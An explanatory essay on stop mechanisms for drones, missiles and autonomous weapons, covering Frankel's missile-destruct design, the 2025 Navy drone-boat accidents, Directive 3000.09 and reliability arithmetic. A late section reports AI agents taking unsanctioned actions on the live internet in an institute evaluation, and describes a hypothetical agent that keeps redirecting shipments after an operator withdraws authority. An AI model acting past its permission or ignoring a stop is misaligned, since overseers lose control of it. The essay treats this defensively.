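With termination by command, the machine stops only when it receives a stop signal. Termination on loss of signal makes the machine stop when it no longer receives permission to continue, so operators can stop it by ending their transmission.

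If the receiver fails, nobody can stop a machine that runs until it receives a stop command, whereas a machine that needs permission to keep running stops by itself. The Snark missile of 1956 was of the first type, so it flew on when low voltage disabled its destruct system.

Termination on loss of signal can fail if the ground station sends permission automatically, because the station will go on sending it while the operator is asleep or looking at another screen. The operator therefore has to renew the permission deliberately, for example by holding down a switch. Termination on loss of signal also stops healthy machines whenever the link drops for too long, and an enemy with a jammer can cause that without knowing any code.

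To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose that drones run away on ten of an air force's 10,000 flights. Termination on loss of signal wrongly ends one flight in 200, because links often fail, but misses only one runaway in 100. Termination by command wrongly ends one flight in 10,000 but misses one runaway in five, because the fault that causes a runaway often also damages the radio or the power supply.

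| In 10,000 flights with ten runaways (invented figures) | Loss of signal | Command |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 50 | 1 |
| Runaways missed | 0.1 | 2 |

If each false stop destroys an aircraft, termination on loss of signal costs 49 more aircraft and prevents 1.9 more runaways:

break-even = (50 − 1) ÷ (2 − 0.1) ≈ 26 aircraft per runaway

Termination on loss of signal is better only if one missed runaway does more harm than losing about 26 aircraft. An armed drone loose over a city could easily do that much harm, but a small unarmed one over a desert could not.

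The break-even point depends heavily on conditions. If an enemy jams one flight in 20 for long enough to stop it, the false stops rise to 500 and the break-even point rises to about 263 aircraft. If runaways are ten times rarer, the break-even point rises to about 258. A test range and an army at war can therefore reasonably choose different stops for the same drone. The army also has to count any harm to whatever the drone was protecting when it came down.

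### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

Both errors do the most harm with nuclear missiles. A single runaway missile could destroy a city if the stop failed, and a false stop that worked on every missile would disarm a country. The United States fits destruct systems to its missiles for test flights but leaves them off the ones it keeps ready for war.

*Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* on the original objection to a system for stopping missiles in flight. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, feared that the Soviet Union might learn how to blow up all the command's missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, an early commander, argued that the mere existence of a recall mechanism would give people with inside knowledge a way to disable the weapons.

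Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued the other side in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988). *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) then set out a full design. Frankel pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a missile launched by accident, but that the United States had never deployed the means to do so. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several contractors and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea.

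Frankel's system would destroy a missile on command rather than on loss of signal, because otherwise an attack on the transmitters in a nuclear war would bring down the defender's missiles. Sensors would detect each launch and report it to a control centre. If the launch was unauthorised, the centre would send the missile a coded signal through satellites. At the highest level, the people who could order a launch would also decide on destruction. Below that level, Frankel wanted different people to handle launch and destruction.

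#### Whether there is time

Allen and Levin put the flight of a land-based missile from the United States to Russia at about 30 minutes. During the last minute or so, hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals for much of the time, which leaves about 29 minutes to detect the launch, decide and transmit. Frankel allowed ten minutes to transmit 50 different codes, each sent six times with long pauses, so one missile's code would take 12 seconds. A missile from a submarine may arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave its owners less than 14 minutes to recognise the mistake and act.

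Frankel calculated that a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the Earth could reach the missile with a 12-watt transmitter, even if the antenna on the warhead were a simple one that receives from all directions, so the radio equipment is not the obstacle.

#### Whether an enemy could send the code

Frankel's code is a random number stored both in the missile and at the control centre. Because it carries no meaning, an enemy who intercepts one code learns nothing about the next. The receiver listens only for a short time and accepts only a few attempts, so the chance of a correct guess is:

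chance = attempts allowed ÷ possible codes

A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. With 100 attempts, an enemy has about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code for a particular missile. If the enemy makes 100 attempts on each of 400 missiles with separate codes, the chance of guessing at least one code is about one in 107,000. Each extra digit halves these chances, and a modern designer would use a much longer code.

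This rules out guessing, but Power was worried about people with inside knowledge, and stolen codes are a harder problem. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly, keeping them in separate groups and splitting each one between several centres. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that the "President would want to be told that there is no risk", but Frankel conceded that no principle could guarantee that espionage would fail.

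To meet that demand, Frankel added a second code that permanently disables the destruct system. The control centre could send it once a president had irrevocably decided to launch, making a stolen destruct code useless. The president would withhold it after a launch on warning, meaning a launch ordered before the incoming missiles had landed, because the warning might be false. Missiles launched on warning would therefore remain vulnerable to a stolen code, but they are also the ones a president would most want to be able to stop, as the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 illustrates.

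The remaining weakness is a flaw in the receiver itself. Separate codes limit what an enemy gains from stealing some of them, but every missile with the same receiver has the same flaw, which makes a common-cause failure possible across the whole arsenal. If two separate teams each designed a receiver for half the force, a flaw in one design would affect only that half. Frankel also reports that retired submarine commanders disliked the system mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable.

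#### Whether a recall would encourage a launch

A president who believes that missiles can be recalled may be more willing to launch them. Frankel saw some benefit in this, because an enemy would find a threat to launch on warning more credible if the president had 20 more minutes to check the warning. He doubted that leaders would launch missiles as a bluff, given their record over the previous 40 years, but that record is poor evidence because none of those leaders could recall a missile. The enemy would also see the launch on its satellites and might fire back before the recall. A recall system is therefore safer if leaders treat it only as a remedy for mistakes and never plan on using it.

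#### Why nothing has changed

The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) describes how Sam Nunn, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, tried to reopen the question. The Air Force and the Navy objected that an enemy could exploit the mechanism. Nunn replied that a country trying to build a missile shield over the world could surely secure one radio link. His reply was a good reason to study the problem but did not prove that it could be solved. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who called Nunn's review overdue, left open whether engineers could build such a mechanism without compromising security. According to Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, Nunn was still arguing for the mechanism in 2001, saying it would be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against an accidental launch.

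Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that modern cryptography has since removed the objection. They write that the United States still has no way to recall a missile, and they propose a one-way link to the missile, with codes set just before launch. Cryptography has improved, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, and such tampering is close to the danger that Power described.

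Frankel and his successors have answered the objection that outsiders could guess or forge the signal. They have not shown that the risk from insiders and hidden flaws is smaller than the risk of an unauthorised launch, and neither they nor their critics have published an estimate of either risk. Frankel recommended parallel American and Soviet studies of the idea, and any such study would have to start by estimating both risks.

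### Checking who sent the stop

Authentication is the machine's check that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. For a stop command, the machine must check that the sender holds the right secret, that the message is not a copy of an old one, and that it is meant for this machine. The stop also needs its own secret, because anyone who steals a secret shared with the ordinary control link can both steer the machine and stop it.

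Anyone using Frankel's split codes must decide how many people or places have to agree. Frankel suggested requiring agreement from any set number out of a larger group, so that losing one centre would not block the stop. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each centre has a 90 per cent chance of being in contact when a genuine stop is needed, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that an enemy has stolen its part of the code.

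| Centres that must send the stop | Genuine stop gets through | Enemy can trigger a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One centre, with no others | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 99% | About 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 97% | About 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring any two of three centres to agree protects the stop better than relying on a single centre, both from enemies and from false triggering. It needs a third centre and enough time for two of them to agree. The figures hold only if the centres fail independently. A shared telephone exchange, or a spy with access to all three centres, would undo the advantage.

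The machine must also be able to check that a stop command is genuine when other parts of it have failed. If the check relies on the main computer or an accurate clock, a fault in either can make the machine reject a genuine command. The stop receiver therefore needs its own means of checking. During maintenance, crews should confirm that the receiver accepts a valid test message and rejects a false one.

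Authentication does not protect a machine from a mistaken order by an authorised person. A US Navy test in 2025 shows how much damage one such order can do.

### The drone boats of 2025

The Navy was testing small uncrewed boats off California as part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly. The boats carried no live ammunition, but their stops worked on the same principles as an armed boat's. In four incidents between May and August, one boat moved when it should have stayed still, and others became hazardous or useless because they were not moving.

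#### The boat under tow, 23 June

The fullest account of the accident is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support boats were towing the drones out of Channel Islands Harbor, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomous mode off. One drone suddenly switched to autonomous mode, in which it had to keep 80 metres away from every other object. It sped off with the tow line still attached, swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water.

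The captain had no way to take control of the drone, which then turned and came towards him. Another captain steered between him and the drone while a third boat picked him up. The episode took three minutes, and he was not seriously hurt.

According to the extract, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that removed the lock on autonomous mode. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. Removing a lock should not by itself start an engine or select a mode, so something else probably went wrong. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that human error contributed, as did software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software. Those failures may explain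 why the engine started, but no published report confirms this.

The rule to keep 80 metres away was a safety measure that worked only if the boat was free to move. The drone could not follow it on a tow line shorter than 80 metres, and its attempts to do so may explain why it pulled so hard. The lock was also flawed, because a remote message could remove it while people were within reach of the boat.

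The Navy's remedy was a physical button on the boats that blocks such accidental commands, and a prominent display of the current mode. The button is a sound choice because no message can press it. Towboat crews should also carry a short-range stop that works directly on the drone, and a tow line they can release with one pull.

#### The stalled boat in July

A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos and identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concludes from the footage that the stationary boat was Saronic's Corsair and the moving one was BlackSea's GARC, a fast 16-foot boat of the type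 that had capsized the towboat.

The boat was lying still with its engine idle, which most definitions would count as safely stopped, but it was in the path of a faster boat that did not avoid it. At an assumed 30 knots, a boat covers 80 metres in about five seconds, too little time for a person ashore to notice the danger and send a command. When one boat in a group stops, it should automatically broadcast its position and condition, and the others should slow or change course without waiting for an operator.

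#### Boats that went idle together

The Wall Street Journal reported an earlier failure, from May 2025. According to the passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked overnight, until 9 am, to tow them in. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, says more than a dozen boats idled. Both accounts may be right if only some of the 30 boats stopped.

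The boats ran software from the defence company Anduril. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that, without an immediate correction, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and that the stories had come from competitors. Neither statement explains why the boats refused their inputs. Refusing an invalid command and idling is a reasonable response for one boat, but if every boat runs the same software and receives the same bad input, the whole group can stop.

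A shared network can have the same effect. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite internet service in August 2025 left Navy drone boats adrift off California. Two dozen boats were adrift for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9 per cent, but a service with 99.9 per cent uptime would still be down for almost nine hours a year.

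In the invented example of 10,000 flights, the 50 false stops were spread over 50 separate flights. If all the drones depend on one network, many of those stops may happen at once. A commander can usually cover for one missing boat, but losing 24 together may leave a whole area unguarded, and there may be too few towboats to collect them. A second link through a different network would reduce the danger, provided the boats can switch to it without using the failed one.

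### Choosing the safe state

The safe state is the least harmful condition for the machine to end up in, and the one it should reach after a stop. The designer has to consider what would happen if the stop came at the worst moment of the mission. For a boat in empty water, cutting the engine is enough. In a shipping lane at night, the boat also needs lights and a working position signal, and it may be safer to move slowly to a waiting area than to halt at once.

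A stopped machine also has to remain safe until somebody arrives. A boat with its engine off will drift 12 nautical miles in 12 hours in an assumed current of one knot. An anchor, or enough power to hold position, would keep it where the crew expects to find it. The designer should compare how long the machine can stay safe with how long it takes to recover the largest number that might stop together.

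Other people may need to see that the machine has stopped, a problem Frankel considered for nuclear missiles. Disarming the warhead in flight would be the cheapest and simplest method, but the country under the flight path would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. He therefore wanted a visible end, such as an explosion that the other side could detect, and an immediate warning giving the missile's position and course. For cruise missiles, he suggested disarming the warhead, turning towards an uninhabited area and climbing to where radar could track the missile. Soldiers near a stopped ground robot with a gun likewise need some sign that the gun is locked before they approach.

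A reversible safe state makes false stops much cheaper. In the example of the 10,000 flights, if a false stop makes the drone land by parachute and repairs cost a tenth of the price of a new drone, the break-even point falls from 26 aircraft to 2.6. Termination on loss of signal then becomes the better choice for many more missions. This result holds only if the parachute stops runaways as reliably as the destructive method.

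A machine's stops should not all have the same trigger, because some do much more harm than others when triggered falsely. A lost signal can be enough to lock the gun, since it is easy to unlock later. Destroying the machine is irreversible, so it should normally require a command or a crossed boundary, as on test ranges under RCC 319. Commands that would do more harm if false should have stricter checks.

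| Command | Harm from a false command | Harm if the machine refuses a genuine one | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the weapon | A missed shot, which may matter in combat | Firing continues | One action by any member of the crew |
| Halt or land | The machine is stranded or in the way | The runaway continues | One action by an operator, with an automatic warning to others nearby |
| Destroy | The machine is lost and debris falls | The runaway escapes | A coded command in two steps from a named officer |
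| Unlock or restart | The machine moves or fires among people | A delay | A coded command and a physical action at the machine |

Restarting, in the last row, needs the strictest checks, because refusing a genuine restart rarely does more than cause a delay. On the towed boat, a single mistaken message removed the lock. If removing it had also required someone to turn a key on board, the message would have had no effect while the boat was under tow. A boat that stops far out at sea can't wait for someone with a key, so its designer may have to allow a remote restart there, provided a second person confirms that nobody is near the boat.

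## Specifying, testing and maintaining the stop

A well-designed stop can still fail if nobody specifies how fast it must work, tests it with the link down or replaces its battery. The people who buy, test and maintain the weapon are responsible for these tasks. Official rules cover part of the work, but each project has to set many of the numerical requirements itself.

### What the American directive requires

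The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on automated weapons. Under its central rule on stopping, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Several other clauses also affect the stop, but each leaves a decision to the designer.

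| Subject | What the directive requires | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | End the engagement or ask an operator | How the weapon detects the problem, and what it does if nobody answers |
| Supervised automatic weapons | Operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a failure | How much damage is unacceptable, and so how fast the stop must be |
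| Controls | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and feedback on the weapon's status | Whether the off switch works when the main computer has failed |
| Artificial intelligence | A way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Whether that way is separate from the AI |
| Changes after the first operational tests | New tests to confirm that critical safety features still work | How many trials are enough |

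The 2023 directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure but has no specific rule for what a weapon should do when it loses its link. The 2012 version prohibited semi-autonomous weapons (those meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected) on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if communications failed. Scharre calls this rule "fail-safe". A drone that has lost its link cannot ask an operator for input, so it can comply with the current text only by ending the engagement. The project should write that down, with the number of seconds the drone may wait for an answer.

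The directive's new definition of an autonomous weapon also drops the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. This change doesn't allow a computer to do the supervising, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The directive also excludes mines and unarmed platforms, so it may not have covered the Navy's drone boats off California, which carried no live ammunition. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review, though not from the design rules. The exemption covers weapons like the Patriot and the Phalanx, which have some of the longest records of accidents. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Fahey blamed an urgent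 order for the poor engineering of the SWORDS robots.

#### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week later the American senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could put troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes Congress's response, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

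The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described confusion over basic terms such as "operator-supervised". The confusion extends to official statements. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines autonomous weapons as those that can engage targets without further input from an operator. According to War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

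Military doctrine is moving from human approval towards human supervision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, targeting guidance from April 2026 describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person monitoring such a system can prevent an action only by using the stop, whereas a person who approves each action can also prevent it by doing nothing. A contract for such a weapon should therefore name the edition of the directive it relies on and copy out the stop requirements in full, so that a later revision of the directive doesn't change them unnoticed.

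### Writing the requirement

"The operator shall be able to deactivate the weapon at any time" sounds strict, but no test could show that a weapon had failed to meet it. A tester needs a time, a starting condition and a final state. The time follows from the directive's phrase about unacceptable damage, once the project has put a number on it:

longest time to stop = rounds the project can accept ÷ rate of fire

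Suppose a gun fires 550 rounds a minute and the project can accept at most five rounds outside the permitted arc. The gun fires five rounds in 0.55 seconds. If the operator takes 0.25 seconds to press the button, 0.3 seconds remain for the electronics and the mechanism. If the operator also needs two seconds to notice the problem, the gun will have fired 18 rounds before the operator starts to react. No button can meet this requirement, so the project needs an automatic firing cut-out for that hazard and can keep the button for slower hazards.

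The requirement for the button might then read: "In every mode, and with the main computer switched off, pressing the stop ends firing within 0.3 seconds. The gun cannot fire again until someone resets it at the mount." The condition about the computer rules out a stop that depends on the same computer that has failed. The condition about the mode addresses a limitation of the Mk V gun at Lohatla, whose computerised boundaries worked only in electric mode. The last sentence rules out a stop that ends when the operator lets go of the button.

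The requirement should also include a reliability figure that the project can afford to prove. Demonstrating 0.999 by trials alone takes 2,995 trials without a failure, as calculated earlier for flight termination systems. A project that can pay for only 299 trials can demonstrate 0.99 if none of them fails, and must support any higher claim by analysis.

### Looking for what could defeat the stop

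For that analysis, the directive refers engineers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard method for system safety. Engineers list the hazards, rate each by severity and likelihood, reduce the risk, and have an official with the right authority accept what remains. Under the standard, they should first try to remove a hazard by choosing a different design, then to reduce it by altering the design. If that is not enough, they add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training only as a last resort.

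At Lohatla, where the guns stood in a row, firing one gun at a time with the other crews elsewhere would have removed the danger to those crews. End-stops are safety devices, an alarm that sounds when the clamp slips is a warning, and an order to lie down when it sounds is a procedure. An operator's stop works only if a warning reaches a person who has trained for it. Although it looks like a safety device, it therefore shares the weaknesses of warnings and procedures, the remedies at the bottom of the list. A project that relies on an operator's stop alone should first show why no remedy higher on the list was possible.

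#### The arithmetic of the chain

A stop that depends on a person works only if every link in the chain works. For this calculation the links can be grouped into five steps: someone notices the fault, decides to act and gives the right command, then the machine accepts the command and something physical happens. If the steps fail independently:

chance that the stop works = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

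If each step works 95% of the time, the whole chain works 77% of the time, so the stop fails almost once in four attempts. Raising each step to 99% raises the chain to 95%. For the whole chain to work 99.9% of the time, each step would have to work 99.98% of the time, and no crew notices faults that reliably.

The formula also shows where to spend money. If all five steps are at 0.95, buying a receiver that raises one of them to 0.999 improves the whole chain only from 0.77 to 0.81. Improving a step helps far more when it is much weaker than the rest. Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6 give 0.58, and raising the weak one to 0.9 gives 0.86. In the air-defence cases, the weak step was usually the first, in which the crew had to realise that something was wrong.

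#### Two stops that share a fault

Adding another stop helps less than it appears to. Two stops that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in 100 if their failures are independent, which gives a reliability of 0.99. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a common battery. Each stop then has a 0.01 chance of failing through the shared cause and a 0.09 chance of failing by itself:

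chance that both fail ≈ 0.01 + 0.09² ≈ 0.018

Two stops that each have a reliability of 0.9 have a combined reliability of 0.99 if they fail independently. If a tenth of each stop's failures are shared, the combined reliability falls to about 0.98, and the pair fails nearly twice as often. If half are shared, it falls to about 0.95, compared with 0.9 for a single stop. The engineer can look for shared causes by listing everything each stop needs to work, including power, a clock, position data, a radio and a person, and marking whatever appears on both lists. The Snark's main supply would have appeared on the lists for both the destruct system's normal power and its emergency battery.

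The operator usually appears on both lists as well. Suppose the chain with five steps at 0.95 gains a duplicate radio and a duplicate cut-off, but one person still has to notice, decide and give the command. The chance of success rises from 0.77 to 0.85. More duplicate equipment cannot raise it above 0.86, the chance that the person gets all three human steps right. A machine that also stops automatically when it crosses a boundary avoids this ceiling, at least for faults that the boundary can catch.

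### Testing the whole chain

The radio, the switch and the crew can each pass a separate test even if the complete stop fails. A test of the whole chain begins with a fault that the crew doesn't expect and ends when someone at the machine confirms that it has stopped. The testers time each step, because the remedy for a four-second delay depends on whether the crew took three of those seconds to notice the fault or the radio was slow.

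Under the directive, testers must also identify any new operating states after a software change. An operating state is a condition such as neutral, manual or autonomous, and a state transition matrix is a table showing which states can follow which. Changes to that table may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. The number of possible transitions grows quickly:

possible transitions = n × (n − 1), for n states

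A boat with six states has 30 possible transitions between them, and a seventh state adds another 12. The tester should confirm that the forbidden transitions cannot happen and send a stop command during each of the permitted ones, since a command that arrives mid-transition can expose a fault like the Fire Scout's. On the boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025, the transition from under tow to autonomous mode should have been impossible.

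#### Revoking authority everywhere

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article published in Eurasia Review in October 2026, proposes a stricter demonstration for military AI. A contractor would have to show, under operational stress, that an operator can withdraw authority from every program or machine to which the main system has delegated part of the job. In the article's hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system after finding unreliable data. The screen acknowledges the order, but a software agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

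Similarly, the control program for a group of drones may stop at once while the drones to which it has already sent targets fly on. If each drone receives the abort command 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.92 for eight drones but only 0.61 for 50. For a 0.99 chance that all 50 stop, each drone has to receive the command 9,998 times in 10,000. Alternatively, every delegated order can have an expiry time, so that a drone that misses the command stops when its permission runs out.

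An article in Eurasia Review recommends testing the system with an unreliable input, a failed outside service, an order that conflicts with its permissions and an operator who withdraws permission halfway through a task. The evidence that the system stopped must come from records that the AI cannot alter, because its own report may be wrong. Programme offices would also have to measure the time to reach a safe mode without hiding rare delays in an average. If 99 stops take half a second each and one takes 30 seconds, the average is about 0.8 seconds, but a gun firing 550 rounds a minute would fire 275 rounds during the slow stop.

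How quickly a stop must work depends on the task. The article cites an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which software agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, so an hour was fast enough in that case, but an attack drone flying at 100 km/h could reach a city 100 kilometres away in that time.

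The most contentious part of the author's proposal is that the organisation should reduce the system's permissions if nobody can show whether it is still under control. In combat, an enemy could exploit this by jamming the channel that carries the evidence. The author asks for a proportionate reduction rather than an automatic shutdown, which partly answers this objection. For example, a drone that stops sending evidence could lose permission to attack new targets but keep permission to fly home.

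### Software that changes after its tests

Most military AI learns from a fixed set of data before deployment and then stays the same, but a continual-learning system keeps updating itself from new data after deployment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej explains that this undermines certification because the approval covers a system's behaviour at one moment and under specified conditions, and both the behaviour and the conditions may change. An enemy can also use camouflage or decoys to feed the system misleading data. The weapons in Areej's recent examples from Ukraine, including the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, did not learn in the field, so the danger she describes is still a forecast.

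New conditions weaken a test even if the software stays the same. If a share d of real encounters differs from anything in the tests:

real failure rate = (1 − d) × rate in the tests + d × rate in the new conditions

Suppose a weapon misidentified 1 per cent of objects in its tests. In combat, a tenth of the objects are of a new kind, and it misidentifies 30 per cent of those. If its error rate for familiar objects stays the same, its overall error rate is 3.9 per cent, almost four times the rate in tests. With software that learns, the rate for familiar objects can change too. It may improve, but the old trials cannot show whether it has, because they tested different software.

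A safer way to use new data is to collect it in the field, train the software at a base, test the result and load it into the weapons as a numbered version. The crew then knows which software it has and can go back to the previous version. The process takes time, which matters in a war where the enemy changes its decoys every few weeks. The directive requires AI software to be quick to reprogram and changes to be appropriately tested, and these two aims conflict when a project is short of time.

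Separating the stop from the software it stops makes the conflict easier to manage. If the stop is part of that software, any update could change it, so the team must test it again after each one. If it takes 299 trials to demonstrate a reliability of 0.99, monthly updates require 3,588 trials a year. A separate circuit that blocks the firing mechanism doesn't change when the software does. The team can test the circuit thoroughly once, then check after each update that the connections still work.

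An independent stop also protects against faults that no test has found. A program that has frozen or learned something wrong may not process a request to stop. An article in Eurasia Review similarly argues that when events move too fast for people, limits need enforcement that the AI cannot rewrite or bypass. In a weapon, a small, fixed program on its own processor can compare the position, the barrel angle or the time with set limits and cut the firing circuit if the weapon exceeds them.

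Like any built-in limit, such a monitor can detect that a drone has left its area but not that the vehicle it is targeting is an ambulance. An independent stop is therefore least effective against recognition errors inside the permitted area, and learning after certification also weakens the tests most for these errors. That is a strong reason to keep learning switched off in a deployed weapon's target recognition, even if the project allows it elsewhere, for example to save fuel.

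### Checks before use and practice for the crew

A stop spends nearly all its life unused, so it can fail without anyone noticing. How long the failure stays hidden depends on how often someone checks:

average chance that the stop is dead ≈ days between checks ÷ (2 × average days until it fails)

The approximation holds if the checks come much more often than the failures. If a receiver fails on average once in 1,000 days and the crew checks it every 100 days, the chance that it is dead when needed averages about 5 per cent. Checking it daily reduces this to about 0.05 per cent. Making the receiver ten times as durable, but still checking it every 100 days, would reduce it only to about 0.5 per cent.

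A check of the stop works only if it exercises the parts the stop depends on. An indicator light can be green even when the stop has no power. The crew should disconnect the main supply, trigger the stop on its own battery and confirm that the firing circuit opens. They should also look to see that any backup battery is in place and measure its voltage under load.

Checks and repairs can also introduce faults, as the upside-down test cable did on the *Abraham Lincoln*. Every maintenance job should therefore end with a test of the stop, watched by someone who did not do the work. Designers can enforce this by preventing the weapon from arming until it has recorded a successful test since the casing was last opened.

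The project team also has to decide in advance which test results will mean the weapon cannot be used. The shore team in the *Chancellorsville* test saw its control system misbehave several times in one day and still launched the drones. A written rule to end the day's flying after two control faults would have taken the decision to launch away from people who wanted to finish the test. Test results must also reach whoever relies on the equipment. On the *Gettysburg*, the people on watch did not know that the ship's IFF was not working.

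The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained on the system's capabilities and to review that training periodically. Drills can show how quickly a particular crew can stop a particular gun, which certification can't, provided the crew uses the real switch, gets no warning and sometimes finds that its usual method doesn't work. Someone should time every drill and record the slowest result as well as the average. If a crew has done 20 drills under similar conditions, there is about one chance in 21 that its next attempt will be slower than any so far. Allowing ten seconds because the slowest of 20 drills took ten therefore means accepting a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent.

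Operators should also practise continuing essential work without the AI, according to an article in Eurasia Review. A crew that has never defended its ship in manual mode will hesitate to switch off automatic mode, even when it is plainly wrong.

### Reporting faults

The army that owned the gun at Lohatla did not know that a pin had failed on a similar gun abroad. A useful fault report lets other owners check their own weapons within days. It gives the part, the serial number, the software version, the mode, what the operator ordered and what the machine did. Owners should also report faults that an operator stopped successfully. If an operator halts a gun after two stray rounds and nobody reports it, the next crew may face the same fault with a slower operator. If owners also recorded operating hours, engineers could estimate how often a weapon malfunctions, which they cannot do from the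 public cases.

The directive requires the services to monitor weapons after fielding and to retest them when the design or the surroundings change, but this may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The reviewers surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps staff to apply its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

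Pressure for speed affects safety reviews too. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo the defence secretary signed on 28 September 2026 to field counter-drone weapons faster. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests show a low or manageable risk, officials can give interim approval before the longer paperwork is complete. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable for a base that drones attack every night.

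The rule is sensible because repeating an identical review wastes time, but deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. A gun that was safe on a desert base may need different end-stops beside an airport, and a software update that its maker calls minor may alter how the gun responds to a stop. The memo also requires each service to use clearances that another has already given, so fault reports need to reach every service that relies on the same clearance. If the Army's approval lets the Navy field a weapon, an Army report of a failed stop should automatically reopen the Navy's approval.

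### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains the clearest international commitment to a stop. It is voluntary and led by the United States, and by November 2023 it had the support of 47 states. They undertake to be able to respond to unintended behaviour "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", as quoted in Eurasia Review. The wording closely resembles the AI principle in Directive 3000.09. The declaration sets no time limit and doesn't require the means of deactivation to be separate from the system.

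Governments have discussed stronger rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, the states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

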